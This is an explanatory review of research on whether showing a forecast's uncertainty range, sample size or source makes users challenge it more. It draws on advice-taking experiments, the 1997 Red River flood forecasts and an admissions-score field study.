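# How showing a number's range, sample size and source affects whether users challenge it

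## What it means to challenge a number, and how it is measured

Forecasts and estimates guide many routine decisions, such as how much stock to order, whether to grit a road or how many nurses to put on a shift. Most people who use these numbers did not produce them. They see a figure, sometimes with a range, sample size or source, and have to decide what to do with it. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how far people follow numerical advice, and researchers in human–computer interaction later studied the same question for advice from software. Their work bears on which additions to a number lead people to question it, and whether people then question the right numbers.

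Challenging a number here means any act that does not take it as given, including checking it and overriding it. For example, a stock planner at a retail chain might see a forecast that demand for one product will be 100 units next week. She can accept the forecast and plan for 100. She can check it, perhaps by looking up last year's sales or asking a colleague whether a promotion is coming. Or she can override it and plan for 130.

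### What a display can add to the figure

A sales forecast of 100 is a point estimate, which is a forecast given as a single figure. The display can add a range, such as a 90% chance that sales will fall between 80 and 120. It can also show how much data the forecast is based on, such as 104 weeks of past sales, and give the source in a provenance label, which states who or what produced the number, from which data, by which method and when.

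Two kinds of range look alike on a screen. A prediction interval is a range for a single future outcome, such as next week's sales, while a confidence interval is a range for an estimated quantity, such as an average. With two years of steady data, the planner's system might place average weekly demand between 98 and 102, but demand in any one week could still be 85 or 118. If she reads the narrow range as a forecast for next week, she will be far too sure of it. Researchers do not always use the two names correctly. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) showed people statements such as a 75% chance that two football teams would score between 30 and 60 points in total, and called these prediction intervals confidence intervals.

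Users can compare a range with what happened, whatever method produced it. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the ranges. If the planner's display shows 90% ranges, the outcomes for about 45 of the next 50 weeks should fall inside them. If only 35 do, coverage is 70% and the ranges are too narrow.

A range can be wide for different reasons. Aleatory uncertainty comes from variation in the outcome itself. Customers buy more in some weeks than in others, and two more years of the same sales records will not change that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge. A product that went on sale three weeks ago may have a wide range mainly because the system has little data on it, in which case more weeks of data would help. Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025) explain in *Balancing the Unknown* that adding variables has a different effect from adding cases. A promotions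 calendar could reduce the aleatory part of the planner's range by accounting for some of the swings that had looked random, but each added variable also tends to increase epistemic uncertainty, because the model has more to learn from the same number of weeks.

### The advice-taking experiment

Much of the evidence on how people treat such numbers comes from one experimental design, called the judge–advisor system. A participant gives an estimate, sees advice and then gives a final answer. The experimenter changes one feature of the advice for only some participants, then compares how far the two groups' answers move from their first estimates.

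Gaertig and Simmons used versions of this design in 12 studies with 17,615 participants. In most of them, people predicted the scores or hits in upcoming games and then saw a statistical model's best guess beside their own. Some saw only the model's guess, while others also saw a range. Participants earned a bonus for accuracy, so ignoring good advice cost them money. In most of the studies, they chose for each game whether to submit their own prediction or the model's. In one study they made a single choice for all the games, and in two they could enter any new number.

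For free revisions of that last kind, the standard measure is the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{first}}{\text{advice} - \text{first}}$$

Suppose that before looking at the display, the planner expects to sell 130 units. She then sees the forecast of 100 and settles on 115. The weight she gives the forecast is (115 − 130) / (100 − 130) = 0.5, because she has moved half of the way towards it. The weight would be 0 if she stayed at 130 and 1 if she adopted the forecast. It can also fall below 0 or rise above 1. It would be −0.2 if she moved away from the forecast to 136, and 1.2 if she went past it to 94. People usually lean towards their own view, and *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) puts the usual average weight at 0.2 to 0.3.

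That average can mislead because weights tend to cluster at 0, where people keep their own figure, at 1, where they adopt the advice, and somewhere between, where they blend the two. A mean of 0.5 could describe ten planners who each split the difference, or five who ignore the forecast and five who copy it. Himmelstein and Budescu therefore model two steps, first the decision to decline, adopt or compromise, and then the size of any compromise. When they reanalysed experiments in which people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from humans, they traced the difference to the first step. Participants adopted the algorithm's figure outright more often, but those who compromised did not move further towards it.

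The formula is also unreliable when the first estimate is close to the advice. If the two are equal, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. If they differ by one unit, small changes produce extreme weights. For example, a planner who starts at 101, sees 100 and ends at 103 gets a weight of −2. In one of their two weight-of-advice studies, Gaertig and Simmons dropped the 4.4% of observations in which the participant and the model had given the same number and the 9.1% in which they differed by exactly one. They also capped weights at −1 and 1, which affected about 7%. These repairs are reasonable, but the exclusions remove cases in which people already agreed with the number, which a designer would want to know about.

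A weight of 0 can mean that someone took the advice as confirmation of their own figure, rather than that they rejected it. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments in which people were much more likely to keep their own figure when the advice was near it. Near advice also made them more confident. A planner who expected 103, sees a forecast of 100 and stays at 103 may have taken the forecast as confirmation, but she gets the same weight of 0 as a colleague who expected 160 and refused to change his figure.

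Ranges make this worse, because the formula needs a single figure for the advice. Holstein and colleagues used the midpoint. They asked 80 people to estimate the prices of 12 houses each, showed them a range from a simulated AI system and let them revise. Participants moved much less towards the midpoint when their first estimate already lay inside the range. The difference in weight of advice was about 0.57 for the narrowest ranges and shrank as the ranges widened. This behaviour seems sensible. A planner who expected 115 and reads "80 to 120" has no reason to challenge the range, yet if she stays at 115 her weight of advice is 0. On its own, a lower weight of advice under a range is therefore weak evidence that the range made people more critical.

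A planner at work normally sees the forecast before forming her own view, so there is no first estimate from which to compute a weight. Her employer can only log whether she changed the figure and by how much. The order can also affect the final estimate. *Pushing away from representative advice* (2015) compares the two orders in five studies. Participants who saw the advice first adjusted away from it and gave fewer final estimates close to it than those who made their own estimate first. If planners do the same, laboratory weights will overstate how closely they follow forecasts, though the effect may well vary with the task.

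### Trust ratings, checks and overrides

Studies measure challenge in three ways and often don't distinguish between them. The first is a rating of how much the planner trusts the forecast after seeing it, perhaps on a scale from 1 to 7. The second is a count of her checks, such as requests for a source or visits to the sales history. The third is the override, where she changes the number or acts on a different one. Weight of advice and the "switch fraction" both belong in this third group. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the switch fraction as the share of cases in which people drop their initial answer for the advice, so a low switch fraction means that people often override the advice.

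Trust ratings, checks and overrides could change independently. A planner may distrust the system and still accept nearly all its forecasts because she has 400 to clear before noon and no better alternative. Another may think highly of the system but override a forecast because she knows that the model does not include an upcoming school holiday. A third may check the sales history more often after a redesign, find that it supports the forecasts, and override fewer of them than before. Her trust rating could rise or fall.

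The evidence suggests that ratings are a poor substitute for measuring behaviour. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies of automation and found that the correlation across people between trusting a system and depending on it was quite low on average. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained of AI's invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but still relied on it heavily. According to the paper, doubts about AI's competence lowered their trust, but they kept using it because asking a machine was socially easy.

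*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows that people's ratings of an AI assistant can differ from their behaviour when they don't learn the correct answers. Participants discussed a series of reasoning questions with an assistant that had argued for the right answer every time or for the wrong answer every time. When nobody told them the correct answers, the two groups rated the assistant's deceptiveness differently, but their behaviour did not detectably differ. In the final conversation, the assistant with the bad record persuaded them 48% of the time and the one with the good record 38%. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, those figures became 21% and 67%, and the ratings changed accordingly. Ratings and behaviour can therefore agree, but it would be unwise to assume that they do when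 users never find out whether a number was right.

Checks and overrides need separate counts too. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to sort 368,644 of people's replies to AI chatbots. Some accepted the answer, some asked for a source, for grounds or for confirmation, and some disputed the answer or offered another. The last two groups together made up 28.7% of the replies. In conversations about technical problems, answers with hedged wording went with slightly more checking relative to acceptance (a ratio of 1.08) and less disputing (0.86). A single count of sceptical replies would have hidden this difference. These are correlations, and the hedging may not have caused either of them. The method also counts users as accepting an answer if they looked it up elsewhere, found it correct and carried on. Similarly, the planner's system log would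 not show that she phoned a shop manager before accepting the 100.

Gaertig and Simmons note that earlier research on uncertain forecasts mostly asked people to judge the adviser or looked at the quality of people's decisions, without measuring how far they followed the advice. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a paper on AI financial advice, argues for measuring trust and reliance separately and, where possible, recording whether users accept, reject or verify what they receive.

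### Warranted and needless challenge

Good behavioural records still leave open whether the challenge did any good. A warranted challenge is a challenge to a number that was in fact wrong enough to matter, and a needless challenge is one to a number that was not. With acceptance included, there are four possible results:

| | Forecast was close enough | Forecast was wrong enough to matter |
|---|---|---|
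| Planner accepts | Sound acceptance | Missed error |
| Planner challenges | Needless challenge | Warranted challenge |

Suppose a planner reviews 100 forecasts, of which 20 are wrong enough to matter. With the old display she overrides 10 forecasts, 8 of them bad. With a new display she overrides 30, 10 of them bad. Her override rate has tripled, but she catches two more errors and changes 18 more forecasts that were fine. Another design might leave her at 10 overrides, all of them on bad forecasts, which would be an improvement even though the rate stayed the same. Whether catching two more errors justifies 18 needless changes depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and any proper scoring has to include that.

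Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, make the same point about research on AI advice. They reviewed 22 studies and found that rates of agreement and rates of switching, each used in eight studies, do not show whether people relied on the advice when they should have. Ten of the studies used stricter measures, which compare the person's first answer, the advice and the final answer, and count only the cases where the advice differed from the first answer. They leave out the other cases because, if the planner expected 100 and the forecast was also 100, her acceptance would not show whether she relied on the system or on herself.

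Whether following a number helps depends on how accurate the number is. In every condition where Gaertig and Simmons supplied good forecasts, the model came closer to the outcomes on average than the participants did, so people who kept their own estimates tended to do worse. When the experimenters supplied random advice, participants' own estimates were better. A simple override rate would have scored keeping one's own estimate the same way in both cases.

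A planner can be right to doubt a forecast and still make it worse. If the forecast is 100 and she cuts it to 80, but sales reach 130, her change has increased the error. The final figure therefore needs its own score. Even when a 90% range has exactly the coverage it promises, sales fall outside it about one week in ten, so a planner who overrides every forecast will sometimes be right by luck. Distinguishing her from a colleague who knows which forecasts to doubt requires a record of many forecasts, including any they left unchanged.

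## What happens when the uncertainty is left off

Suppose the stock planner wants to order 130 units against a forecast of 100, and her manager asks why. If the display shows only "100", she has to come up with another figure and justify it, while nobody has to tell her how far off the 100 could be. If the display shows a 90% range of 60 to 140, her 130 lies within what the forecasting team expects, and she can ask why anyone would order exactly 100. The main argument against bare figures is that a producer who leaves off the uncertainty makes the user do some forecasting of her own before she can object.

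Leaving off the uncertainty also protects a number's producer from criticism later. If a team forecasts sales of 100 and they reach 130, it can reply that no forecast is exact, because it never said how exact this one was. If it had given a 90% range of 80 to 120, the miss would be clear, and anyone with the sales records could check how often sales fell within its ranges over many weeks. The team could miss less often by giving very wide ranges, but then users would see how little it knew.

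If the argument is right, figures given without their uncertainty should most influence people who have little other information. They should have more influence on a city that is waiting for a flood and depends on one forecaster than on an admissions officer who has an applicant's whole file.

### Why producers give one figure

The economist Charles Manski calls it "incredible certitude" when researchers make firm predictions from unsubstantiated assumptions. For years he has criticised the practice, most recently in *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (Manski, 2026), and urged analysts to predict policies' effects with intervals instead of points.

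One result of leaving the uncertainty off is what Manski calls dueling certitudes, where each side makes a prediction from its own assumptions and the predictions contradict each other. Climate economists, for example, disagree about the discount rate, which sets how much less a future cost counts than a present one. A lower rate favours faster, deeper cuts in emissions. Someone who doubts a result based on one rate can answer with a result based on another, and readers then have two exact answers and no idea how wrong either could be. Manski and two colleagues instead used an interval that covered the rates in the literature.

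Producers often say that their users insist on one number. In a column for VoxEU, Manski retells the story of an economist giving President Lyndon Johnson a forecast as a range. Johnson reportedly answered, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." Manski also recalls a fellow econometrician, Jerry Hausman, telling him that a client "needs a point". He writes that many consultants agree because they think policymakers cannot or will not cope with uncertainty. Climate modellers have made a similar assumption when averaging the outputs of many models into one forecast. These accounts all describe what producers believe about their users, and the producers may be mistaken.

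Producers may also fear that admitting doubt will lose them funding or reputation. In *The lure of incredible certitude* (2018), Manski quotes an older warning that statistical offices defend their work too strongly because Congress might withhold funds if it suspected inaccuracy. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what proposed US laws would cost, also gives single figures. According to a National Academies account, Manski speculated that its analysts know they should add ranges but doubt that members of Congress could handle them, or do not want to disturb the office's reputation for impartiality. He added that such estimates in the United Kingdom do include uncertainty. British practice varies, though. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites a headline release in which the Office for National Statistics put third-quarter growth in 2017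 at 0.4% with only a verbal qualification.

Stating a number's uncertainty is awkward for politicians. In *Perspectives on econometric modelling to inform policy*, an academic discussing minimum alcohol prices in Scotland wanted some acknowledgement that the predicted number of lives saved came from a model, but did not expect ministers to announce 40 fewer deaths "plus or minus 35".

Cost is a more ordinary reason for leaving the uncertainty off. In 1997 the model that the US National Weather Service ran for the Red River could not produce an objective estimate of its uncertainty. The agency's reviewers later expected a replacement to take several years and significant resources. Listing past forecasts beside past floods would have been much cheaper, and the agency had the records to do it.

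### The Red River flood of 1997

The Red River of the North flows between Grand Forks, North Dakota, and East Grand Forks, Minnesota. Its highest level there in the twentieth century had been 48.8 feet (about 15 metres) on the local gauge, in 1979. According to its own timetable, the National Weather Service warned on 13 February 1997 of "severe" flooding, meaning a level at or above that record. A week later the US Army Corps of Engineers, which helps build flood defences, asked for numerical forecasts. On 27 February the forecasters said they expected the river to peak at 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell, and at 49 feet with normal precipitation.

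The figures did some good. The National Weather Service's *Service Delivery* review records that the Corps used them to justify $8 million of early spending on flood defences. But the forecasters then repeated the 49-foot figure for more than six weeks. On 3 April their model showed that the peak might be well below that, but they were reluctant to lower the outlook. A blizzard that began two days later added two to three inches of water to the runoff. The forecasters dropped the condition that precipitation would be normal, since more than that had already fallen, but kept the figure of 49 feet.

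Forecasters needed until 14 April to work out the blizzard's effect, and most users did not know this. People who heard the same figure of 49 feet after the storm may have concluded that the storm made no difference, according to the National Research Council's *Communicating Uncertainties in Weather and Climate Information* (2003). City officials had meanwhile added a three-foot buffer to that figure and prepared for 52 feet.

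The forecasts then rose in steps:

| April 1997 | River level at the time | Forecast peak |
|---|---|---|
| 13th, morning | 42.8 ft | 49.0 ft |
| 14th, afternoon | 43.7 ft | 50.0 ft |
| 16th, afternoon | 48.4 ft | 50.0–50.5 ft |
| 17th, evening | 50.9 ft | 51.5–52.0 ft |
| 18th, morning | 52.0 ft | 53.0 ft |
| 18th, evening | 52.6 ft | 54.0 ft |

The forecast did not go above 52 feet until the river had already reached that level. Two of the forecasts in the table are ranges, but they are only half a foot wide and give no probability, and the river rose above both. Each small increase in the forecast encouraged the people fighting the flood to add "just one more foot" to the levees, and in the end they had no time to move their effort to critical buildings or higher neighbourhoods. The Corps had told its construction staff on 16 April to raise the levees to 54 feet.

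Water was coming up behind a dike in Grand Forks by 4.15 a.m. on 18 April 1997, according to the University of North Dakota's *Flood of '97 Timeline*. Levees on both sides of the river failed that day, and a fire destroyed eleven buildings downtown. By the evening of 20 April, three-quarters of Grand Forks residents had left. The river peaked at 54.35 feet on 22 April. The National Weather Service's *Event Overview* puts the damage around the two cities at $3.6 billion and attributes no deaths directly to the flooding.

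### What a range would have shown

After the flood, the agency's survey team compared earlier spring outlooks with how high the river had risen. The National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology* lists eleven outlooks for East Grand Forks between 1980 and 1996. Their figures for normal precipitation were off by an average of 3.2 feet. Six were too high, by up to 9.2 feet, four were too low, by up to 4.3 feet, and the 1980 figure was exactly right.

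Applying those errors to the 49-foot outlook gives a range of about 40 to 53 feet. If 1997 had been a year like the others, the chance that its error would fall between the lowest and highest of the eleven earlier ones would have been ten in twelve, or 83%. The river had exceeded the outlook by more than the city's three-foot buffer in one of the eleven years, 1989, so officials could have put the risk of a flood above their 52-foot defences at very roughly one in ten.

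A margin of "plus or minus nine feet" would misrepresent this record, because both nine-foot misses were overestimates. The National Research Council puts past error at about 10%, which gives a range of roughly 44 to 54 feet. The actual peak was just above the top of either range. Still, both ranges extend beyond 52 feet, which is what the city most needed to know in February.

Eleven outlooks are a small sample, and 1997 differed from the others because forecasters had to extrapolate beyond their measurements. Forecasters first predict the flow of water, then convert it into a height with a rating curve, which is based on past measurements of both. They had no measurements above 48.8 feet, so they extended the curve. This added epistemic uncertainty, whereas the uncertainty about the rain and snow still to come was largely aleatory. The software marked the extension on the forecasters' charts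 but gave no explicit warning.

The extrapolation mattered more than the weather. On 16 April the forecasters expected a flow of 110,000 cubic feet per second, close to the actual flow when the river peaked, and their curve converted it to a height of 50.5 feet. The National Weather Service's *Hydraulic Analysis in the Grand Forks Vicinity* shows that a different curve, which the Corps had drafted for a flood-control study, converted the same flow to 54.0 feet. Getting that second number required both the Corps' draft and the predicted flow, but the public forecasts gave only the height. The survey team later recommended publishing the flow too, for users able to interpret it.

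The Corps' curve was wrong at the highest flow, 137,000 cubic feet per second, where it gave 57 feet when the river stood at 52, so it would be unfair to say that everybody overlooked a correct answer. The Corps said it had no reason to prefer its own curve until the river passed the 1979 record, early on 17 April. In February, an honest forecaster could have said only that the conversion was untested at these levels and might be off by several feet.

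### Who was responsible

The Weather Service's reviewers blamed the forecast error mainly on river hydraulics that the agency's methods could not model. They also found that users had misread the forecasts. Many took the outlook's two figures, 47.5 and 49 feet, as a minimum and a maximum, although in about half of past years the river had reached or passed the higher figure in that year's outlook. Some treated the later forecasts of the peak as a ceiling, and others treated them as certain. The 49-foot figure even reassured people, because it was only 0.2 feet above a flood the city had survived. Lynn Stauss, the mayor of East Grand Forks, told the Associated Press in *Lessons from the flood* that residents had relied on the 49-foot figure and would have prepared better if forecasters had stressed the uncertainty.

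But local officials also made their own choices. According to the National Research Council, officials in Grand Forks wanted a single number, and by relying on it they in effect handed their responsibility to the Weather Service. Fargo, upstream, gave up certain streets to save other parts of the city, while Grand Forks and East Grand Forks tried to save everything. The forecasters had also warned of the danger. In March an agency official promised "more water than you've ever seen before", and sales of flood insurance rose sharply. Todhunter (2011), in *Caveant admonitus ("Let the forewarned beware")*, faults both forecasters and local officials for planning around the most likely outcome and neglecting the worst case. If that is right, a range might not have been enough, because officials could have simply planned for its midpoint.

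The missing range was probably less decisive than it looks in hindsight. Levees began to fail at 51.6 feet, below the level the city had prepared for, so a higher target alone would not have kept the water out. But a range in February would have given officials seven weeks, instead of the day or so that the actual forecasts left them, to decide what to do if the levees failed, including which neighbourhoods to give up first.

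The survey team also asked users in Grand Forks what they wanted instead, and their answers differed. Some preferred a single best estimate. Others wanted a range, but only a narrow one, or said they would use only its highest value. Some asked for the probabilities of several levels. The belief that users want one number was therefore true of only some of them.

The Weather Service eventually moved to probabilities. For its 2009 outlook, it ran the model once for each past year on record and gave the river a 50% chance of reaching 38.6 feet at Fargo (MPR News, *Forecasters project major Red River flooding*, 2009). A National Weather Service outlook (2020) lists the chances of exceeding given levels along the river. The agency also mapped the riverbed, added 20 gauges, put the bridges into its model and began phoning emergency managers. Because it made so many changes together, nobody can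 say how much the probabilities alone have helped.

### Admissions officers and the score they happened to see

The officials in Grand Forks had little to check the forecast against. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) studied admissions officers at a selective US university, who had plenty to check a score against. In the 2022 cycle, the officers read each application with a model's score from 1 to 10 beside it. The score was a decile, so a 10 meant that the model placed the applicant among the 10% most likely to be admitted. It came without a range or any other sign of how reliable it was.

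The researchers had built two models of similar accuracy, one trained on a single year of past applications and the other on two. Across 19,545 applications, the models gave different deciles to 73.2% of applicants, and the average gap over all applicants was about one and a half deciles. The researchers randomly chose which model's score to display for each application, and officers did not know which model it came from. If officers relied heavily on the score, applicants whose higher score was displayed should have been admitted noticeably more often.

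Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, officers admitted about 4.4% when they saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points has a standard error of 0.33, so it could easily be due to chance. The effect also did not grow steadily as the two scores moved further apart. When they differed by four deciles, showing the higher score sometimes went with more admissions, but at five deciles one of the two comparisons pointed strongly the other way.

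The data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. With a base rate near 4%, a one-point increase would mean a quarter more admissions in this group. The experiment therefore rules out a strong dependence on the displayed score but not a modest one.

This limits the burden-of-scrutiny argument. Officers had essays, recommendation letters and each applicant's background, and the university presented the score as a rough guide to where to spend attention, with no cut-off. An officer who thought a 4 was too low did not have to produce a 7 and defend it, because she could admit the applicant based on the rest of the file. A planner who must enter a number, or a mayor who must choose the height of a levee, cannot set the figure aside in this way.

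Other field evidence suggests that experts with their own information can also recognise which numbers to challenge. Lee and colleagues cite a study of child-welfare hotlines in which workers were less likely to follow a risk score when it was displayed incorrectly, even though an override needed a supervisor's approval. But discretion can also do harm. In research they cite on bail in Kentucky, judges overrode the recommended default in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

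Lee and colleagues give two possible explanations for the admissions result. Officers may have given the score little weight, or they may have used it but ignored differences of a decile or two. Admission rates rose with the displayed score, which the researchers take as a sign that the scores mattered to decisions. That inference is weak because they had trained the models to predict admissions, so the scores would track decisions even if no officer looked at them.

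The experiment also cannot show what displaying the uncertainty would have done, because no officer saw both scores, a range or a note that an equally accurate model might place the applicant three deciles lower. Testing that requires experiments that compare a bare figure with a range. The university had no correct answer for each admission, so the researchers could not separate warranted challenges from needless ones. If officers were discounting every score by the same amount, a range might have helped them distinguish applicants whose scores were similar across the models from those whose scores differed widely.

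## Choosing between a single figure and a range

Most firms plan with point forecasts, which give a single figure, according to *Choice under uncertainty*, a chapter in a textbook on demand forecasting. A designer who also has a range can show it beside the figure, show it instead of the figure or leave it out. In the largest set of experiments on the effect of adding a range, users challenged the number slightly less often when they saw one. If a bare figure discouraged objections by hiding how far off it could be, they should have challenged it more often.

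### The same forecast with and without a range

Gaertig and Simmons showed people the same best guess either with or without a range. In their biggest study, 3,842 American football fans predicted the total points in 13 upcoming games. For each game, they then chose between their own prediction and a statistical model's, which came either alone or with a 75% range of 15 points either side. People who saw only the best guess chose the model's prediction 30.4% of the time, compared with 33.1% for people who also saw the range.

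The other sports studies gave similar results, with following rising by about 3 percentage points on average. It rose in nine of the ten, and in five of those the rise was too large to attribute to chance. In the tenth, a baseball study, it fell from 50.6% to 49.6%, a drop that chance could easily explain.

The effect also appeared outside sport. In July 2020, 3,622 people predicted how many confirmed COVID-19 deaths the United States would have reported by 1 August. Some saw only a model's figure, such as 146,000, while others also saw its 95% range, such as 140,000 to 158,000. The range raised the average weight of advice from 0.48 to 0.52. In the last study, 1,959 people had help from a human adviser in guessing, for example, how many of 100 survey respondents preferred politics to sports or owned an iPad. They chose the adviser's figure 34.8% of the time when it came alone, 40.6% with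 a 75% range and 40.8% with a 95% range.

A range might lose its appeal once people have seen outcomes fall outside it. To test this, Gaertig and Simmons showed some participants in three baseball studies the adviser's earlier forecasts next to the results. In two of the studies, people who saw this record followed the new forecasts less, by about 4 and 5 percentage points. In the third, they followed the forecasts 9 points more, possibly because they also learned from the record how many hits a game usually has. Seeing the record did not detectably change the effect of the range. But participants never learned how their own choices turned out, whereas a planner does every week.

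All of these effects are small. Even with the range, the football fans kept their own predictions about two times out of three. Showing a range will probably not make users much more critical or destroy the forecast's authority.

### Bad forecasts gain from a range too

In one study, Gaertig and Simmons gave 1,233 baseball fans advice that was a random number of hits between 13 and 26. Adding a range of nine hits either way raised the rate at which they followed the advice from 31.1% to 35.4%. Because the participants' own predictions were more accurate than the random ones, the range led them to give up the more accurate number more often.

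Another baseball study compared good and random forecasts directly. All participants had seen how the model did on 15 earlier games. They chose its forecasts about 8 points more often when the forecasts were good, so they could tell good forecasts from random ones to some extent. Showing a range did not widen that gap, because it had almost the same effect for both kinds of forecast. That effect was not clearly different from zero in this study.

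The survey-guessing study contains a less obvious case of the same problem. For each question, the experimenters randomly set the adviser's figure to be exactly right, 5 too high or low, or 11 too high or low. The 95% ranges extended only 7 to 10 either side of the figure, so the true answer lay outside the range whenever the adviser was off by 11. That would happen about two times in five, although a 95% range should miss only one time in twenty. Participants had no way to discover this, and they still followed the adviser more.

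In these studies, showing a range discouraged both warranted and needless challenges. A company that adds ranges to a poor forecasting system may see fewer overrides and wrongly conclude that its planners understand the forecasts better.

### Why a range can make a forecast more persuasive

People may find a forecaster who admits uncertainty more credible, particularly about something as hard to predict as a football score. Önkal and Bolger (2004) found a preference consistent with this in *Provider–user differences in perceived usefulness of forecasting formats*. They asked 102 business students in Turkey to pick stocks using forecasts in four formats, then rate each format's usefulness from 1 to 7. The students gave 95% ranges an average of 5.5 and point forecasts 4.7, the lowest of the four. But the students were taking a forecasting course, so they probably understood ranges better than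 most users do.

A range may persuade people by raising their opinion of the advice or by making them doubt their own estimates. In the survey-guessing study, it raised ratings of the advice, on average, but did not lower people's ratings of their own estimates. Before choosing between their own figure and the adviser's, participants rated the accuracy of each on a scale from 1 to 9. The adviser's figure averaged 5.37 when it came alone, 5.67 with the 75% range and 5.77 with the 95% range, although the figure itself was no more accurate. Participants' ratings of their own figures stayed at about 5.7.

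When Gaertig and Simmons controlled for ratings of the adviser, the range's effect on choices shrank from 5.9 percentage points to 2.1. This suggests that credibility explains much of the effect, but they had not planned the analysis in advance, and it is correlational, so something else might have raised both the ratings and how often people followed the advice. In the other studies where people rated their confidence in the adviser, the range did not reliably increase it.

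### Users inside the range and users outside it

The average also hides a difference between users, because a range can make some overrides easier to defend and others harder. Suppose the display shows a sales forecast of 100 units with a 90% range of 85 to 115. A planner who expected to sell 110 can point out that her figure is well within the range. Her colleague who expected 130 would find his override harder to defend, because the range implies only about one chance in twenty that sales will exceed 115.

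Gaertig and Simmons looked for this pattern by separating participants whose first prediction lay inside the range from those whose prediction lay outside it. They split the people who had seen only the best guess in the same way, using the range that the others saw. Some of their results are below. The first four rows give the share of choices in which people took the advice, and the last row gives the weight of advice.

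| Study | Inside, figure only | Inside, figure and range | Outside, figure only | Outside, figure and range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball, good advice | 37.6% | 37.2% | 69.8% | 81.2% |
| Baseball, random advice | 26.2% | 28.0% | 45.8% | 58.8% |
| Football, largest study | 23.6% | 26.5% | 56.2% | 60.5% |
| Survey answers, 75% range | 25.4% | 23.4% | 37.1% | 44.8% |
| COVID-19 deaths | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.56 |

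When people's first predictions fell outside the range, they followed the advice significantly more if they saw the range, in eight of the eleven studies that allowed the comparison. When their predictions fell inside it, seeing the range usually made little difference. They followed the advice significantly more in two studies and significantly less in one, on COVID-19 deaths. The analysis was exploratory, but people made their first predictions before they saw any advice, so it is fair to compare the single figure and the range within each group.

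There is therefore fairly strong evidence that a range leads a user like the colleague at 130 to move toward it, but much less that it helps a user like the planner at 110 keep her own figure. She would probably often have kept it anyway, since people tend not to change their estimates when advice is close to their own view. A range might still help her justify her figure to a manager, but these participants did not have to defend their choices.

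The split may also help explain why the effect varied between studies. In the sports studies, between 70% and 95% of first predictions fell inside the ranges, so few people could learn that their prediction was far off. In the survey-guessing study, most first predictions fell outside the ranges, and the overall effect was about twice as large.

Holstein and colleagues found a similar difference in their first house-price experiment, where participants never saw the midpoint of the range. For a range of 10% either side of the midpoint, their fitted results imply an average weight of advice above 0.8 for people whose first estimate was outside the range and about 0.3 for people whose first estimate was inside it. When the range was wider, people outside it moved less, but people inside it moved about as much as before. In a second experiment, with another 80 people, those inside the range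 again moved less than those outside.

Every participant in both experiments saw a range, so the results cannot show what people would have done with a single figure. They do support the more limited conclusion that people use the edges of a range to test their own estimate, largely keeping it if it falls inside the range and changing it a lot if it falls outside.

This test sorts users by how close they are to the forecast, which may have little to do with how good their reasons are. The planner at 110 may have only a hunch. Her figure is within the range, but it is still a worse estimate than 100, and repeatedly adding 10 units without a reason will usually increase the error. Her colleague may know that a rival shop is closing next week. If the model has no information about rival shops, its range does not allow for the closure. If sales then reach 127, the range will have made it harder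 for the colleague to make a justified override, while making the planner's needless one easier.

### Telling users what kind of uncertainty it is

A range could come with a label explaining its width. In their first experiment, Holstein and colleagues told half of the participants that the ranges reflected "data uncertainty" (aleatory uncertainty) and the other half that they reflected "knowledge uncertainty" (epistemic uncertainty). Each group had a tutorial on its term and had to pass a test on it. The label did not significantly affect how far people followed the advice. Reliance seemed to fall a little faster with increasing width under the "knowledge" label, but that could easily be chance (p = 0.08).

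The second experiment compared a plain range with a range accompanied by a rating of each kind of uncertainty, from very low to very high. Average reliance hardly differed, at 0.48 for the plain range and 0.45 for the one with ratings. When uncertainty was high, people who saw the ratings rejected the advice outright somewhat more often. The ratings may have made people more critical, as Holstein and colleagues suggest, but the experiment did not measure whether the rejections were justified, and a bare warning of "very high" uncertainty might have had the same effect.

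Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026), in *More Than Confidence Scores*, did find a difference when they asked 240 people to predict health insurance costs with the help of an AI system. Participants relied less on its predictions when told the uncertainty came from randomness in the data than when told it came from gaps in the model's knowledge. The weak trend in the house-price experiment was in the opposite direction. Until further studies resolve this, designers have no good basis for choosing one label over the other to make people rely more or less on a forecast. The label may still be worth showing if it tells users whether to wait for more data.

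### When stating the uncertainty reduces following

The insurance experiment also had a group that saw no information about uncertainty, so it can address the main question. Both kinds of uncertainty information made people rely less on the predictions, the opposite of what Gaertig and Simmons found. Participants still rated the system slightly more useful and satisfying when it showed uncertainty information.

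The amount of uncertainty a display shows seems to affect users' trust. *Layers of Uncertainty* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2025), an earlier abstract that appears to describe the same experiment, reports that high stated uncertainty reduced trust compared with the prediction alone, while low stated uncertainty raised it. This is sensible, because someone who sees only "$9,000" has to guess how reliable it is. She should trust the figure more if she learns that the error is probably small, and less if she learns that it could be several thousand dollars.

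Research on unpredictable tasks suggests another reason a wide range could put people off. *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) reports nine studies with 4,820 people. As outcomes became harder to predict, participants became less willing to use an algorithm, even the best possible one. They turned to their own judgement, although unpredictability makes human forecasts worse too. According to Chicago Booth's account of the research in *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, they did so even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average.

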